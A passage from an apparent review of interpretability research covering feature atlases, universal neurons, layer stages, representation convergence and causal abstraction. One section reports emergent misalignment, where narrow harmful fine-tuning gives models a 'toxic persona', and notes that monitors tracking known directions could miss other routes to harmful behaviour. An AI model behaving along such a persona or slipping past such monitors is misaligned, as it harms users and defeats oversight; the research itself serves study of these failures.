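| *NeuroCogMap* | Autoencoder features | Responses to many tasks | 270 parcels |
| *FNF* | Numbers in a layer's output | Independent signals in ordinary text | 64 networks |
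| Li and colleagues | Attention heads | Shared activity in ordinary text | Communities of heads |
| Saha and colleagues | Directions | Training to separate two functions | Two subspaces and a remainder |

None of the six studies tests its regions against another's, and their maps can't be laid over one another as two atlases of the cortex can, because they have no common surface. A test looks feasible, though, since three of the teams worked on Llama-3.1-8B or its instruction-trained version. Someone could silence the language units from the localizer in that model and see which parcels and which communities of heads change. If the methods had found the same region, the changes should be concentrated in a few parcels and communities.

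Different methods can lead to different conclusions about the same units. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) re-examined several parallels with the brain in 17 models. They located neurons for particular human languages, but an apparent imbalance between the languages reversed when they ranked neurons by activity instead of estimated effect.

The findings about number neurons depended just as much on the method. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how linearly their activity tracked the number, they found only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily as the number increases. With a more flexible criterion, they also found neurons that prefer a particular number, in all 17 models. They recommend selecting units on one set of examples and testing them on another. In one model, the apparent selectivity of single neurons for a concept fell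 from about 6 to about 2 on new examples.

### The five requirements applied to atlases

These atlases are appealing mainly because a person can read a list of 270 named parcels, but not a list of millions of features. The names may inspire too much confidence, though. "Fact-Retrieval Core" sounds like a part with one job, while the evidence is only that a group of features tends to be active on certain texts.

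These atlases have wide but uneven coverage. An atlas based on tasks can show a function only if some task uses it, so one built from school problems and trivia would not clearly show a model's tendency to deceive. The study with the best causal evidence, by Han and colleagues, examined only the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task. It shows which abilities suffer without those neurons, but not how the neurons produce an answer, just as lesioning the microprocessor did not reveal its adders.

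Repeatability differs sharply between methods. The pattern of overlap between the 46 tasks was similar in all six models (average rank correlation 0.70), but the theory-of-mind localizer failed in a second study from the same laboratory. The obvious next test of *NeuroCogMap* is to repeat the whole procedure with a second autoencoder on the same model.

*NeuroCogMap* has made the most progress on prediction, since its descriptions can be used to predict activity on new texts. A more demanding test would be to choose a task that wasn't used to build the atlas, predict which parcels it needs, and then check whether silencing those parcels impairs performance on that task but not on others.

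## Findings that recur across models, methods and research groups

The atlases divide models into regions, and nobody has yet matched one atlas's regions with another's. However, some broader findings recur across models and laboratories. Separately trained models contain similar features, their layers work in a similar order, and a few directions strongly influence broad traits such as a harmful persona. Some researchers argue that the representations of all capable models, and perhaps of brains, are becoming more alike.

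A finding may recur across models because of how networks learn, because it is an artifact of the method, or because most language models learn from much the same web pages. If it reflects how networks learn, it should still appear when the training data changes. An artifact of the method should appear even after a researcher scrambles the data so that there is nothing left to find.

### Neurons that reappear in a second copy

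Networks should be most likely to learn the same parts when they share a design and training text and differ only in their random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such copies of GPT-2. For each neuron in one copy, they searched every other copy for the neuron whose activations over 100 million tokens correlated best with it.

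A search through tens of thousands of neurons always finds a fairly good match by luck. The team therefore repeated it with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result:

excess = average over the other copies of (best match among neurons − best match among random mixtures)

If a neuron's best matches average 0.80 and the random mixtures reach 0.25, its excess is 0.55. The team called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, but noted that it had no principled basis for choosing that threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) met the threshold, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

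So even under ideal conditions, a map of one copy's neurons is mostly useless for the next copy. The few universal neurons, however, were usually easy to interpret. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, another in medical text, and a third lowers the probability of numbers that could be recent years. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that more than 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Silencing universal neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse.

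Two copies of a model may be more alike in their larger structure than in their neurons. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared maps of four small models with different random starts and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in the maps' overall shape. The clearest exception was a structure related to spacing, which developed differently in two of the four. The paper examined the first model more thoroughly than the other three.

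### One dictionary for several models

SAEs can find concepts spread over many neurons, but two SAEs trained on the same model may share fewer than half their features. A poor match between the SAEs of two models could therefore mean that the models differ or only that the SAEs do.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tested how much of the overlap between SAEs comes from the data. It compared SAEs trained on different datasets and counted a match only if neither feature had another candidate partner. Between 25 and 57 percent of features matched, compared with at most 15 percent of principal components on the same data. Similar datasets alone would not explain that difference.

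Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four small models from different families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same numbered list of features. The shared dictionary explained 80 percent of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83 percent for SAEs trained separately. The models' activations on a shared feature were also 1.8 times as strongly correlated as those on the best-matched features of separate SAEs.

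Some of that agreement comes from the training method, which often makes the models select their features jointly and also requires each model's features to reconstruct the activations of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore measured the correlations when each model selected features alone. They also point out that the training never rewarded features for having the same meaning, yet labels written for the shared features described the separate models about as well as labels for dedicated SAEs did. That comparison included only labels that had passed a clarity test.

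A model that wasn't used to train the dictionary provides a better test. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained a dictionary on four models and later added a fifth, OLMo. On matching inputs, the overlap between the 32 strongest features in OLMo and in another model, divided by the number of features in either set, was about 0.6, or roughly 24 shared features out of 32. The original four models agreed with one another no better. OLMo had no influence on the dictionary, but an adapter was first trained to translate its activations into the common format. The result shows that such a translation exists, but not that OLMo would have produced the same features by itself.

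Researchers have done fewer tests of whether circuits recur. In the best-known case, they used the same tracing method on Claude and Gemma and found that both models represent Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### The same concept in French, in code and in a drawing

Features can also recur within one model when two texts express the same meaning in different forms. In September 2025, Anthropic measured the overlap between the features active in English and French versions of the same text. The overlap grew with the length of the text, which could mean that the model gradually builds up the meaning, or only that longer texts activate more stray features.

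The researchers tested these explanations by comparing first sentences with last sentences, which are about equally long. Last sentences overlapped more with their translations than first sentences did. In unrelated English and French paragraphs, first sentences overlapped more than last sentences. Stray activity, or features for position in the text, should have affected related and unrelated paragraphs alike, so the growing overlap seems to reflect meaning.

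A month later, Anthropic described features that respond to the same concept in prose and in pictures made of text. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to "@" signs used as eyes in faces typed on a keyboard, and to the circles for eyes in SVG, a code for drawing shapes. It does not respond to an "@" with no face around it. When the researchers moved the code for the eyes ahead of the rest of the drawing, the feature stopped responding, because nothing earlier in the code indicated a face.

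When the code for a dog was reordered, the feature for mouths responded most to the dog's red collar rather than its mouth. Steering showed that related features also affect what the model draws. When the researchers subtracted a "say smile" feature, the model drew a frown in both formats, and at half that strength it drew a straight mouth. The steering results are causal evidence, but they come from a few examples that one company tested on its own models and asks readers to treat as preliminary.

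Research on open models also suggests that language models use some of the same representations and mechanisms for different languages. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probing studies that found grammatical information common to several languages, and circuit studies that found shared mechanisms for English and Spanish. Probing and circuit analysis rely on different assumptions, so their agreement is more convincing than another study using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would be.

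Shared features also tend to occur in particular layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found features common to at least nine of 15 languages mostly in the early and middle layers, and features for a single language mostly in the middle and late layers.

### A common order of layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such an order by deleting one layer at a time or swapping two adjacent layers in eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which ruined the output.

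The team proposed four stages based on these results and several other measurements. The model first joins fragments of words into whole words and names, attending mostly to nearby tokens. It then builds up features of the text while making little progress toward a prediction, as the logit lens shows. From about halfway through the layers, neurons that promote particular next words become common. In the last layers, neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them, which sharpens the final choice. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and describe averages, so the model may process a given token differently.

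Later work has confirmed the first stage in detail. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined twelve models and found that a few attention heads near the start send a weak signal from the previous fragment of a word to the last one. An MLP then combines the two. This assembly happens mainly in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. How far it extends depends on the way a model encodes word order, not on the model's size. A single direction in the early activations predicted whether the assembly would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.97 on natural text.

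The best evidence for the later stages comes from translation. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, such as well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. They copied the activation at the last token of the good run into the bad run, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied that activation from a good run on a different sentence.

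In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying activations at layer 16 could switch the output to English, and a different sentence worked as well as the right one. The activations at that layer therefore favored English output but didn't encode the content. At layer 17, copying from the right sentence began to help and copying from the wrong one began to hurt. The same boundary appeared in a reading test, where accuracy when copying from the right passage was 22 percent at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Copying from the wrong passage left accuracy near the 25 percent expected from guessing. The model selected a particular language other than English only around layer 24.

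Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Qwen and a Llama model, at different depths. They also found that the switch to English behaved like a single direction but that no set of SAE features reproduced it, which is a reason not to rely on SAEs alone.

### Disagreements about the middle layers

The middle of the network is less well understood. Lad and his co-authors could delete middle layers with little effect, but *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disturbing middle components does more damage than disturbing outer ones in models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families. The first study tested models on ordinary text, where most words are easy to predict, so it could have missed layers that a model needs only when it has to combine rules, as the second study's test required.

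*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) questions part of the original evidence. Attention to the previous five tokens falls gradually through the network, which could mean that later layers collect information from further away or just spread their attention more widely. The relative contribution of attention also declines smoothly, with no sharp boundary between stages.

Every transformer receives tokens at one end and has to produce a token at the other, so some of the order across layers is unsurprising. The claim that the most abstract content lies in the middle is more interesting. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports this arrangement in a model trained only on artificial data, whose statistics the researchers controlled completely. Early in training, the model used only pairs and triples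 of neighbouring symbols, and only its first layers were active. Later it represented the deepest hidden structure of the data in its middle layers and used the second half of the network to refine the prediction. Shared training text therefore cannot fully explain why this arrangement recurs across models.

The preference for English recurs in all three models that Qian and Scherrer tested. This agreement could easily come from the training data, since the field trains its models mostly on English.

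In the J-lens experiments, processing also changed about a third of the way through Claude and Qwen. This result is compatible with the four proposed stages but only partly independent of that work, because Wes Gurnee worked on the universal neurons, the four stages and the J-lens.

### Directions for a harmful persona

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow task. In 2025, researchers discovered that if this training uses one kind of bad example, such as insecure computer code, the model can start to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

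OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare models before and after training that made them misaligned. It found features for misaligned characters. Adding or subtracting these features made the models more or less misaligned, and a "toxic persona" feature had an especially strong effect. That feature sometimes showed that a training run was going wrong before tests of the model's answers did. Further training on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could reverse the misalignment.

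*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, University of Bonn, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety rules. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering single features made as many as 62 percent of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and could restore nearly normal behavior in misaligned models.

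To find out where the features came from, the Bonn group then searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. If models learn the persona from such stories, any model trained on the web would probably acquire something like it. The agreement between the two groups would then be real, but it would be better evidence about the training data than about neural networks in general.

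*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a related direction for the character a chatbot normally plays. Certain prompts can push a model away from the assistant end of this axis, and it can also drift away during some ordinary conversations. The evidence on refusal is less specific. In the NeuroCogMap experiments, steering a few parcels made Gemma2-2B refuse nearly all of a set of harmful requests, but a parcel contains many features and may not correspond to one direction.

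These studies are good evidence that a single direction can have a large effect on a trait, but weaker evidence that the trait lies along only a few directions. A difference of means always gives one direction, however complicated the trait is, and in the Bonn experiments several distinct features could each cause misalignment. To show that there are only a few directions, a researcher would have to remove them, train the model on harmful examples again and find that misalignment no longer emerged. If there are others, a monitor that tracks only the known directions could miss a model that becomes harmful along a different one.

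### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues made the most ambitious claim in 2024, proposing that whole representations converge toward one shared statistical model of reality, even when networks are trained with different goals, on different data and in different media. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the objects we see are shadows of ideal forms. If it is true, language models and vision models should represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve.

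To test this, one needs a measure of similarity that works for models of different sizes. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). A researcher runs the same inputs through models A and B and subtracts each model's average activation. For each model she then makes a table K, whose entries are the products w·h from the section on probes, but now between the activations for every pair of inputs. The score is

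CKA = (sum of the products of matching entries in K_A and K_B) / √(sum of squares in K_A × sum of squares in K_B)

Suppose each model has a single neuron. In model A, its centered activation is 1 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −2 for "car". In model B, the values are 1, 0 and −1, so "dog" lies halfway between the other two. The tables are

| | A: cat | A: dog | A: car | B: cat | B: dog | B: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
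| cat | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car | −2 | −2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squared entries add up to 36 in one table and 4 in the other. CKA is therefore 9/√(36 × 4) = 0.75. The order and number of the neurons don't affect the result, because the tables record only relations between inputs.

### How the measure can mislead

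CKA can be high for two models that have nothing in common. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another, so each input resembles only itself. If this is true in both models, their tables of similarities between inputs look alike. For activations that are pure noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, the score is about d/(d + n), which is 0.89 when d is eight times n. Real activations are less random, so the effect is smaller, but it still raises scores more for wide models than for narrow ones.

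*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified this problem and a second one. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, and so more chances of a high score. Since better models tend to be wider and deeper, their scores would rise even if their representations did not become more alike.

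The remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of such analyses exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. For example, a score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.89 becomes 0.27.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's quality was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For a second measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, the correlation was still about 0.85 after correction. The team concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to one another, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

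### What the models agree on

Two models can share nearest neighbours simply because the collection is small. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 images with captions, and in a set that size the nearest neighbour of a particular car may be the only other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The vision model could then match a car to another in the same pose, while the language model matched its caption to one about the same make. The share of neighbours common to both models fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Pairs of models that worked in the same medium still shared between 35 and 62 percent.

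When Koepke and colleagues instead kept the neighbourhood at 1 percent of the collection's size, the agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. The team also extended the comparison to 55 language models and found that newer models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not correspondingly more similar to the vision model.

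*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs as well as the local one. The team connected all the inputs in each model using the set of links with the shortest total length. Better models had more links in common, even after the shuffling correction, but did not agree more on the lengths of the links. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 percent of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the earlier measure of local agreement.

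Shi and colleagues also defend the original hypothesis against part of the criticism. In one model family, correcting the best score over all layers turned a rising CKA trend into a falling one, but when they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend still rose. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question and that the studies disagree largely because their measures require different degrees of agreement.

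*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that SAE features usually agree across models more than raw activations do, especially across media. Some of the disagreement in raw activations may therefore be noise or detail outside the main features.

### Comparisons with the brain

If capable networks converge on a model of reality, brains might share that model. Most studies test this by fitting a linear map from a language model's activations to a person's fMRI signals and checking how well the map predicts the signals for new text. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and judged that together they support the Platonic hypothesis. Several of the studies found that larger models predicted the signals better.

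Some studies in the review fit that verdict badly. When one compared trained models with untrained models of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A larger model gives the linear map more numbers to work with, even if the model has learned nothing. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, already predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions, although capability kept growing with more training.

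The largest comparison of neural networks with the brain appears to show that better models resemble the brain more. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The language models read captions of the same photographs. The correlation between performance and similarity to the brain was 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models. During training, similarity to the brain rose before performance did, and the team suggests that it may be a necessary step toward higher capability.

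Simpler explanations are possible. The study measured similarity with CKA, and the better language models were often wider and deeper, so some of the 0.89 may come from the bias that shuffling removes. Many of the models also belong to a few families, so they amount to fewer than 36 independent cases. Brain similarity would also rise early in training if it depended mostly on simple properties of language that every network learns first.

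A 7-tesla fMRI experiment separated the effects of word choice and sentence structure. Thirty people read 108 sentences, many of which used the same words in different roles. Researchers compared how similar the sentences were to one another in the brain and in various models. Across all sentence pairs, transformers matched the brain's language network no better than a simple average of word vectors. For the pairs designed to share words, the correlation for transformers was slightly negative (−0.045), while a model that explicitly represented who did what reached 0.047. Both figures are small, but they suggest that much of the usual similarity between models and the brain comes from the words alone.

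SAE features can show what the common part contains. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used them to predict eight people's brain responses to 200 sentences. General features, such as those for people, scenery and emotions, were more useful than finer ones. In many frontal regions, responses could be predicted fairly well from how unexpected the words were, so hardly any features were needed. The agreement is mostly coarse, as it is with images and captions.

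Comparisons with brains also provide little support for the order of layers. Shen and colleagues found that layers around the middle of language models were most similar to the brain. But *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found no significant regional differences for 92 percent of layer pairs in GPT-2 and 75 percent in Mistral. If most layers predict a region about equally well, we can infer little about what the region does from the layer that predicts it best.

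### Ranking the findings

This section ranks findings by giving most weight to interventions, agreement between methods with different assumptions, and controls for chance. Some claims are narrower here than in their original form because the narrower versions have much better evidence.

| Rank | Finding | Likely source of the agreement | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early layers assemble words and late layers prepare the output | Networks: many designs and even artificial data show it | What the middle layers do, and where stages begin |
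| 2 | One model uses some of the same features for a concept in several languages and formats | Networks, with a bias toward English from the data | Few interventions outside individual cases |
| 3 | Different models agree on broad categories of input | Networks and data, in unknown proportions | The agreement disappears in fine detail |
| 4 | Separately trained models share some individual features | Networks and data, plus joint training in some studies | Only a few percent of neurons match |
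| 5 | A few directions govern broad traits of behaviour | Probably data, and partly the method | Nobody has ruled out further directions |
| 6 | Better models approach one shared representation, which brains also have | Partly the method | Corrected measures and untrained models weaken the trend |

The fifth finding has stronger causal evidence than the third or fourth, and someone who wanted only to change a model's behaviour could reasonably rank it higher. It ranks lower here because the claim depends mostly on the word "few", and the steering experiments don't test whether the number is small.

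The column on sources is the least certain part of the table. Researchers could improve it by training the same architecture on two sets of text that share no documents, and preferably few subjects, then repeating the comparisons of neurons, features and personas. If a feature for villains appeared in both models when only one was trained on stories about villains, the feature would be hard to attribute to the data.

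## When a higher-level description is true of a network

Most of the findings that recur across models concern single features, directions or layers. To explain how a model does a task, a researcher needs a higher-level description, such as "it works out which state the city is in, then names that state's capital". Such a description is easy to write, but it is harder to say what would make it true of a network, because none of the network's billions of numbers is labelled "state".

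### Marr's three levels

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations it uses and the steps it takes. The implementation level covers how its physical parts carry out those steps. If a mechanical calculator and a child with a pencil both add column by column and carry the one, they share the first two levels but differ at the third, because the calculator uses gears and the child uses a brain.

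We can observe a neural network's outputs, and its weights fully specify its implementation, but we lack a description at the algorithmic level. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say that interpretability's job is to provide one, and they warn against "just-so" stories, which sound right but have no connection to the model's internal workings.

### Matching interventions

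Causal abstraction is a theory of when an algorithm is more than such a story. It treats the network and the algorithm as two machines whose parts a researcher can change. The algorithm is true of the network if matched changes to both always give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

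Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. Running the altered network and translating its state with τ must give the same result as running the altered algorithm.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with the added requirement that the algorithm must predict the result of every swap. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y and stores their sum at a certain location.

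Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), copies the activation at that location and pastes it into the run on (1, 2, 3). In the algorithm, the same swap replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

If the network outputs 12, the hypothesis has passed, but this pair of inputs is a weak test. A location that stored y + z would also give 12, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. Copying from (4, 7, 9) instead separates all the possibilities:

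| What the location stores | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 12 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x + y + z | 20 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the share of correct predictions, called the interchange intervention accuracy. Unlike a probe, this test rules out locations that later layers never use.

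Different features can share neurons, so the location need not be a group of neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains this map, usually a rotation, so that as many swaps as possible produce the result the algorithm predicts.

Geiger and colleagues describe a case that required the rotation. A small network had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. No set of neurons corresponded to the step "is this pair the same?", but the researchers found that step after a rotation.

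### Descriptions that fit some of the time

A perfect match is rare even for simple arithmetic. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, every description with an intermediate step matched the network for some swaps but not others. Descriptions that added the first two numbers first did better than those that started with another pair, probably because the model processes text from left to right.

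Pîslar and colleagues point out that if 70 percent of swaps succeed, the account could be mostly right or completely misleading. They suggest using different accounts for different inputs and leaving some inputs unexplained. On a logic task, single accounts fitted at most half of the inputs perfectly, while one combination fitted 75 percent. Part of that gain comes from selection, because the team sorted the inputs by which swaps had worked.

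They also describe a trade-off: a description that specifies more steps explains more but can be wrong in more ways. For example, the account "the model produces the total" passes every test but doesn't explain how the model produces it.

The best-fitting description of a network is not always the best explanation. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as matching. A description that includes this exception fits perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that the simpler description, which leaves the exception out, lets us say that the network misrepresents that pair, and that simpler descriptions may also predict better.

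### Several explanations for one network

Two competing explanations of the same network can also both pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A simpler network shows how rival descriptions arise. In this network, two neurons each add the same two binary inputs, so each has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. The next layer outputs 1 only if the two activations total 2, which means the network computes XOR ("at least one but not both"). If a researcher counts activations of both 1 and 2 as "yes", a neuron detects that at least one input is 1. If she counts only 2, it detects that both are. She can explain XOR by giving the first label to the left neuron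 and the second to the right one, or the other way round. Both descriptions fit all four possible inputs, but they differ on what each neuron does.

Interchange interventions would rule out both accounts of this network. Copying either neuron's activation from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0) gives a total of 2 and an output of 1. Under each account, the output should be 0 when the copied activation comes from the neuron that account labels "both".

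In the real XOR network, however, many competing explanations passed the intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. When they started from circuits instead, they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

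Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow these to one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once, up to four, reduced the number. Language models learn far more tasks, which might reduce it further, but they also have vastly more neurons.

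Nobody can list every explanation for a language model, and partial searches have produced mixed evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed in structure but did the same job. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that circuits from different but defensible choices of analysis were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence.

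If the circuits do the same job, a description of that job can be correct even though no single set of parts carries it out. That would mainly be a problem for maps of where in the network the job is done. The problem is much worse if the circuits do different things, because the researcher's choice of analysis then partly determines the explanation.

### How a flexible map can fit any algorithm

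The alignment map causes a separate problem. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, and some features may need a more complicated one. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions every algorithm for a task is true of every network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.

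The network that adds three digits illustrates the idea behind the proof. Suppose a researcher wants to show that the network adds y and z first, at a layer where it doesn't. Every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation. The map then puts y + z in one coordinate and a label for the whole input in the others.

The researcher copies the first coordinate from (4, 7, 9) into the run on (1, 2, 3), which gives a sum of 16 with the label "1, 2, 3". No real input produces this combination, because 2 + 3 is 5. The map can therefore convert it back into any unused activation, including one that later layers turn into 17, the answer the hypothesis predicts. A map that does this for every pair of inputs passes every test. But the map itself does the addition, and a map built the same way could have supported x + z just as well.

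Such maps can be learned in practice. The team used the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name, as in the Mary and John example. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched untrained Pythia models almost perfectly, although these models produce only random output. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with the most flexible map, the algorithm matched it almost perfectly from the start.

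Linear maps gave more sensible results, with accuracy rising roughly in step with the model's own. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify the inference. Restricting the test to linear maps risks missing real variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but the test is worthless if every map is allowed.

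### Restricting the map

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps or rotations, partly for convenience and partly because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. However, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even a linear map can connect two directions that are unrelated in the model.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (g, n), where g is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one. Later layers ignore g and produce a plural verb if n is positive and a singular verb if n is negative. "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−1, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" has (1, −1), so the model correctly continues both with "is".

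The researcher now uses a linear map to rewrite each activation as u = g and v = n − g. The man's sentence becomes u = −1, v = 0, and the woman's becomes u = 1, v = −2. Copying the woman's u into the man's sentence gives u = 1, v = 0. This converts back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model continues with "are". The swap seems to show that a female subject causes a plural verb.

The team found this "parasite feature" in Pythia-1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. This account is easy to reject, because without the intervention the model writes "is" after "the woman". A more worrying case involves a hypothesis from a benchmark for causal methods, that models adding two-digit numbers use a variable for carrying the one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the team's map found a direction that changed the tens digit just as this hypothesis predicts. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered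 the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly seemed to depend on that direction. Sutter and colleagues caution that other parts of the model may have compensated for the deletion.

They also offer a way to spot such features, by comparing the direction that separates the inputs with the direction that controls the output. In subject–verb agreement, a genuine case, the same direction separated singular from plural subjects and controlled the verb. In the parasitic features, the two directions were at right angles.

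This problem is most serious when researchers train the map on the results of the swaps. It is less serious for the experiments that replaced Texas with California, or "spider" with "ant", because researchers had not fitted the features to the answers those swaps were supposed to produce.

### Requiring predictions, or accepting several descriptions

Another reply is to require a description to work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach questions about which maps to allow. In the experiments with names, the flexible map did not meet this requirement, because it did well on new sentences with familiar names but failed when all the names were new. The inputs have to be new in kind, though, because the parasite features passed a test on unseen sentences that resembled the training sentences.

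One can also accept that a network has several correct descriptions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. On this view, a description only has to be useful for prediction or control.

The comparison with mechanics works only if the rival descriptions agree everywhere, and descriptions of networks are usually not guaranteed to do so. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can disagree without limit on unseen data. This matters to someone who wants to know how a model will behave in untested situations, though it may not matter to someone who wants to correct one kind of answer.

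These replies are stronger together. A description is fairly credible if it needs only a simple map, if removing the variable harms the task, and if it predicts behaviour on new kinds of input. Few of the descriptions in earlier sections have passed all three tests.

### The case for starting from the top

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott reject trying to understand neural networks by building up from their parts. They argue that these networks are complex systems, like the weather or a living body, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce patterns that no single part contains. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision neuron by neuron.

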